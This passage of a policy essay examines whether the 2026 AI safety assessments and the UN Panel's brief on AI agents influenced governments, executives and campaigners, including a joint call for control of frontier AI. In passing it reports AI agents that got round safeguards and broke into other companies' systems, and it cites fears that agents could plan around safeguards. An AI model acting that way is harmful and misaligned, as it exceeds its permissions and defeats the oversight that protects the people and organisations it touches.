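Five people discussed the new Safety Report in a session at the India summit in February 2026, and their discussion was technical in the way critics predict. Digital Watch's summary of the transcribed session lists standards, guardrails and independent evaluation among the points on which all the speakers agreed. Adam Beaumont, who directs Britain's AI Security Institute, wanted many outside evaluators to check models much as accountants audit companies.

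The choice of speakers explains some of it. Bengio had chaired the report, and Beaumont's institute houses its secretariat. Alondra Nelson and the moderator, Lee Tiedrich, had been senior advisers to it. The fifth speaker, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, said the most about political choices. She compared her country's position to running an airport, since Singapore builds no aircraft but has to care whether they are safe. She also warned that badly aimed rules would give citizens a false promise of protection.

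Teo mentioned a law that requires online services to remove harmful AI-generated images once someone notifies them. Singapore had passed it the year before, so the 2026 report can't have prompted it. She used the session to defend a policy her government already had, and politicians probably use most expert reports the same way.

The Preliminary Report reached governments more officially, because the General Assembly had created the Global Dialogue partly to hear from the Panel. Discussion of the report in Geneva in July is therefore weak evidence of influence. How its sponsors presented it is more revealing. According to UN News' *‘The science is here’: UN chief welcomes first global AI assessment*, Guterres said at the launch that "We can no longer say we did not know", which makes inaction look like a refusal to accept the facts. He then left the choice open by adding that what to do with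 the science was "up to all of us".

Ressa went further and made a value judgement, calling the risks to societies, security and the human species "too high". UN News published this judgement under a heading about understanding risks, just before a list of the Panel's scientific findings.

### The September call for control

On 21 September 2026, the day the Panel published its brief on AI agents, 22 political leaders issued a joint statement about the most advanced AI models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists the signatories, who came from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Neither the United States nor China signed. The statement stayed open for signatures, and a day later Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier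 AI control call*.

The leaders asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, make verification possible and call states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. This was more cautious than the request for a UN watchdog that some reports described, including newsletter writer Linford's *Twenty nations ask the UN to referee the AI frontier* (2026). The leaders also wanted companies to submit models to mandatory tests before release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents.

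The statement mentions neither the Safety Report nor the UN Panel. It cites recent cases of AI systems getting around safeguards and breaking into real systems, and warnings from "leading scientists and executives" about the pace of development. Those scientists could include people who wrote the assessments. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the Finnish president's office's press release about the call, mentions warnings from researchers and from the heads of the largest American AI companies. It also cites Guterres, who had called uncontrolled AI one of three existential risks.

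The clearest evidence about causes comes from Norway, whose prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the call with Finland's president. Five days before the launch, Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) reported that warnings about AI had led him to telephone leaders abroad. He said it was thought-provoking that the heads of three big American AI companies were warning about their own businesses. He added that governments would have stepped in if three arms manufacturers had said they were losing control of their products.

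Digi.no mentions two other warnings from the same period. More than 1,000 American AI workers had signed an appeal to slow development, and Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. Støre was therefore already seeking a joint response before the Panel published its brief, so the brief may have drawn attention to the call but can hardly have prompted it.

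The remedies in the call are fairly technical. The leaders want AI to remain under human control and poorer countries to have access to its benefits, but they do not discuss who should own AI, whether to slow it down or which systems nobody should build. McNeil could reasonably call this list narrow, but 20 governments as different as Iceland's and Kazakhstan's could probably agree only on a short list, whatever experts had written.

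A Norwegian minister came closer to discursive depoliticization than the statement did. When the broadcaster NRK asked what an appeal would change, the digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, said there was no other solution when a few companies in a few countries control the research frontier. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026), an article on the interview, reports that he meant there was no alternative to regulation. Politicians can present a choice as a necessity without a scientific panel.

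### Who used the reports, and for what

Other people did use the Panel's brief that week. The table compares four sets of demands and the evidence behind them.

| Who | What they wanted | Evidence they pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of 20 countries and the European Commission, 21 September | Mandatory tests, common standards, perhaps a new institution | Break-ins by AI systems; warnings from scientists and executives |
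| Guterres, 22 September | "Responsible pacing" of AI | The Panel's brief |
| Bengio, 23 September | Licences for advanced AI, compulsory liability insurance, incident reports | Agents' recent behaviour, validated by "many independent experts" |
| Future of Life Institute, 24 September | Licences, criminal liability for executives, a halt to self-improving AI | The Panel's brief; the OpenAI incident |

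The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of AI, made the most ambitious demands. In *Statement*, its president, Aguirre (2026), wanted all countries to adopt its whole list immediately and bar companies that failed basic safety requirements from their markets. The article opens with the Panel's warning that safeguards are "unravelling". The word's meaning had shifted slightly in the reporting. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) quotes the Panel as saying that it was unclear whether safeguards designed today would still work once agents could understand them and plan around them, and so "the traditional model of safeguarding" was unravelling. The same story, originally from the UN's own news service, begins by saying that "current firewalls" are unravelling, so a doubt about the future had become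 a claim of present failure before any campaigner used it.

The institute reached its position without the Panel. In October 2025 it had published an open letter calling for a ban on superintelligence until the technology was reliably safe and had public support (The Jakarta Post, 2025). A month earlier, Semafor covered another letter, whose signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and the former Irish president Mary Robinson, that asked for international "red lines" that no AI system may cross. The Panel gave these campaigners a new source to cite for their demands.

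Bengio's demands are harder to classify. In July he told reporters that recommendations would politicise the Panel's work, but in September he told the Security Council that frontier AI should need a licence, as medicines do, and that the companies' race "is not a law of nature". His speech, which he later published, does not mention the Panel or its brief, so he kept to his rule that scientists may campaign in their own name. However, Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) introduced him as the Panel's co-chair, and most of the ambassadors probably remembered that he held that post.

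The argument seemed to continue at that meeting. *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (Shang and Tan, 2026) reports that France wanted rules within the UN and development no faster than people's ability to control it. Russia wanted each state to decide on controls at home. China wanted equal weight for development and security, Britain said the benefits would come only once regulation was in place, and the United States saw no reason to pause. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards and fast reporting of incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Most of these differences concern who should decide and how much risk is acceptable, and the Panel's brief could not have settled them.

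Participation also widened in 2026, often without visible help from the assessments. In March, American trade unions, teachers, actors and Christian groups backed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for people to stay in charge of AI. In September, members of Congress proposed several competing plans within days, according to Linford. One would create an agency able to fine companies 15 per cent of their revenue, another would make companies disclose more, and a third would ban superintelligence.

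Speakers from 128 of 194 delegations raised AI in the General Assembly's debate that month, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation. That increase should not be credited to the assessments, because OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after the earlier debate, and most governments would have started talking about AI after that anyway.

### How much credit the assessments deserve

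Within a short period in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems, the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown, and the UN Panel published two reports. The break-in and the executives' warnings were enough to bring AI to the General Assembly. Støre gave the warnings as his reason for acting, and the Panel wrote its September brief because of the break-in. Something like the September call would probably have appeared without either assessment.

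The assessments could have influenced governments more gradually. About half of the 20 countries had nominated advisers to the 2025 edition of the Safety Report, so some of their officials had been reading drafts about loss of control long before the incident. That may have made it easier for those governments to sign. But Norway and Finland, which started the call, had nominated nobody. Such influence would also be hard to find in public documents, because ministers seldom name the report that first made them take a subject seriously.

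The Panel's brief does not seem to have changed Guterres's or Aguirre's position, but it gave both a better source to cite. Guterres could cite 40 experts from every region instead of a company's blog post, and Aguirre could quote the UN to governments that might have ignored a campaign group.

Company executives may be the more important experts for people who worry that experts are taking over political choices. They persuaded a prime minister to telephone other leaders, they addressed the Security Council, and they sell the products they were warning about. Bengio told the Council that many people suspect the companies' warnings of being "a marketing stunt", and he answered that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. A government that distrusts both OpenAI and its critics needs somebody to do that checking, even if it then decides not to act on the result.
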